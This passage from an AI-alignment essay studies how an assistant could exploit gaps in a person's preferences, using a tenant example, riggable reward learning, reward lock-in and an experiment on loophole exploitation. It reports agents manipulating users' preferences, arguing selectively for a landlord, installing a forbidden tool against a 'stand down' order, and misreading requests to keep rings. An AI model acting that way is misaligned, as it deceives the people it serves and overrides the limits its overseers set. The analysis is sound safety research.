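In the riggable case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. She would ask her mother even if doing so lowered her score by one point under both reward functions, because the easier one would still give her 9 points rather than 1. An agent can also avoid learning. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent asked neither and went straight for the banker's money. It expected 4.9 points under its own mixed reward function but got −0.1 under the correct one.

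An unriggable learning process can still be unsafe. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that must try to win a chess game, with a coin toss deciding whether it plays White or Black. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal so that it must try to lose. White and Black are equally likely to be the side it wants to win whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easy, so the agent always reverses its goal.

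Gaps in a person's preferences make it harder to design a learning process that the assistant can't influence, because no fact settles an exact weight in advance. A process that must produce an exact weight has to get it from later events, which the assistant may control. The process could avoid this by aiming at the range of weights that fit the person's preferences before she met the assistant.

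Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual safeguard. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes down in an hour's time can write one itself, but doing so achieves nothing if its target is the function somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on. For the tenant, the target would be what she would have wanted without the assistant. That may also be indeterminate, since she might have spent the month in either way, and using it would prevent her from benefiting from a conversation with the assistant that clarified her wishes. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the system is running is almost certainly riggable, so people must get a great deal right beforehand to make an unriggable one.

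*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that the problem arises under many definitions of what the system should optimise. In one example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Before he changes, Bob rates the first step at −100, but afterwards he rates each further step at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they occur will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. A system that uses only his initial ratings avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one and change him back if he changes his mind. The paper calls this *reward lock-in*.

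Shortening the system's planning horizon removes the incentive to convert Bob, but it can encourage quicker forms of influence, such as clickbait that attracts people now and loses their trust later. A developer also can't decide from the numbers alone which influence to ban, because, as the paper points out, a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. For example, a patient might dislike the first weeks of a therapy and later be glad of it.

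### Arguing for a wider range

If the assistant may rent any flat that no other flat determinately beats, a wider range of reasonable weights gives it more freedom. Suppose the landlord has a flat that scores 4.5 for location and 2 for space, and the only alternative is B. B is better at every weight up to about 0.615, so the assistant may not rent the landlord's flat while the tenant's range stops at 0.6. If the assistant persuades her or its developer that 0.62 is also reasonable, B no longer determinately beats the landlord's flat, and the assistant may rent it.

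The argument may be honest. If the end of the range is itself indeterminate, 0.62 may be as defensible as 0.6. But a strong optimiser can search through arguments as well as flats. It might find good reasons for extending the range whenever that suits the landlord and never mention the equally good reasons against doing so.

The incentive reverses under a rule that permits only determinate improvements, because a narrower range then permits more changes. An assistant that wants to move the tenant from B to the (7.8, 2) flat would argue that her range starts at 0.41 rather than 0.40. A developer therefore needs to watch for any change to the range, wider or narrower, that happens to permit what the system was already trying to do.

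*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a somewhat similar incident. An agent had a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific one not to install a certain tool. After somebody forwarded it material that made the general instruction more prominent, it installed the tool without waiting for permission. It later said the benefits were so high that "it surely invalidates the previous 'stand down' order". This is a single case, and an explanation given afterwards may not describe what caused the action. The agent was also choosing between instructions, not revising a model of somebody's preferences. But the reasoning in its explanation has the same form, since it used the benefits of an action to argue that the rules allowed it.

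The paper recommends having software enforce prohibitions, because competing instructions can outweigh a prohibition stated in a message. A developer could likewise fix the tenant's range before the search begins and let only her change it. But the assistant would then ignore good arguments for changing the range as well as bad ones. If she started needing treatment at a clinic three times a week, the old range would be wrong, and the assistant would have to stop and ask her before taking the clinic into account.

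### Allowing only determinate improvements

Requiring the system to follow an *unambiguously desirable* policy offers some protection against all four routes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines this as a policy that scores at least as well as the system doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. The system may still influence people, but only in ways that all their possible selves would accept. Among these policies, it should choose one for which no alternative is better for some selves without being worse for others.

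Bob's system would have to leave him alone, because his original self objects to the conversion. For the tenant, the rule is much like keeping the status quo unless an alternative is determinately better, so the assistant could not move her from B to A, however much the landlord paid.

Requiring a policy to be acceptable under every reward function can lead to paralysis, because in many settings inaction may be the only policy that qualifies. A range of 0.34 to 0.66 would rule out even a move from B to the (9, 2) flat, and adding reward functions can only rule out more. An assistant that acts for many people, or considers many ways in which one person might change, may end up doing nothing. The paper suggests that if a system has no unambiguously good actions, people should ask whether to build it at all. That is sensible advice for a chatbot that could change people's politics, but it would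 also rule out a letting agent for most undecided tenants.

The rule also depends on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the tenant's lease on B runs out unless the assistant renews it. Letting it run out is inaction, so the rule allows it. Even the landlord's worst flat then counts as an improvement. A developer can prevent this by comparing every plan with B instead, but then she has to choose the baseline for each new situation. The paper acknowledges that inaction is hard to define in practice.

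### Would a sharp target be safer?

A sharp target can still lead an optimiser to extremes. Suppose the location and space scores must add up to *R*. If the developer fixes the weight on location at 0.6, the assistant must build the (*R*, 0) flat, which scores *R* on location and 0 on space. The indeterminate target at least permits a flat with some of each. With a sharp weight of 0.5, all flats whose scores add up to *R* tie, but raising the weight to 0.51 again requires the (*R*, 0) flat.

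A sharp target is much less vulnerable to a hidden tie-breaker, because it leaves only exact ties open and those are rare. But somebody has to choose the weight, and a landlord who could influence that choice would not need to pay for each let. Fixing the weight at 0.55 would favour A over B for every tenant with this range. The sharp target therefore replaces thousands of separate picks with a single decision that has a larger effect, although an auditor can check one published number more easily.

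If the developer fixes a sharp target in advance, the assistant has no reason to change the tenant's weight just to get a higher score. But her weight may still change, perhaps because of the assistant, which will then pursue a goal she no longer has. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adapts an example from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial reward function encourages him to become a poet and to remain one. If the assistant instead keeps learning an exact weight, it can rig the process as easily as before, and even a small push can be worthwhile. Moving her weight from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the order of A and B, whereas moving the end of a range by 0.02 affects only pairs near that end.

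The same sensitivity matters when the system argues about its own target. The target has no range to widen, but the system can argue for a slightly different weight. When the weight is near 0.5, a very small concession determines the outcome.

### Has anyone tested this?

Searches found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that isolates exploitation of a preference gap. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, come closest. They gave language models a goal, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible, and told them to comply with a user who then asked for "some" rings. Llama-3.1-70B handed over a single ring or other object in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked what the user wanted, it correctly answered "more than one" every time, so it had not misunderstood the request. Other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually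 gave more than one.

In another test, a tax rule had the form "A and B or C", with no comma to show how the terms were grouped. Choi and colleagues presented each case twice, with the high and low tax rates swapped. A model that always read the rule the same way would pay the low rate only half the time. Some models paid it more often, which means they changed their reading to suit their goal. Swapping the rates is a good way to detect a hidden tie-breaker, because it tests the pattern across choices.

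But the user who asked for "some" rings had a definite wish, and the tax rule was ambiguous in its wording, not in anyone's preferences. The researchers also explicitly gave the models the conflicting goal, and used models from 2024 and early 2025. Other work leaves the question aside. *LHAW* (2026), for example, tests how agents cope with missing information in long tasks but expressly excludes instructions with several valid interpretations.

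To test this directly, experimenters would first have to show, with the small-improvement test, that people have a gap in their preferences. They could then reward the system for choosing one option and see whether its choices shift towards that option within the gap but not where the person has a clear preference. They would also need to run the same choices without the reward, since models already favour some brands when nothing else separates the products.
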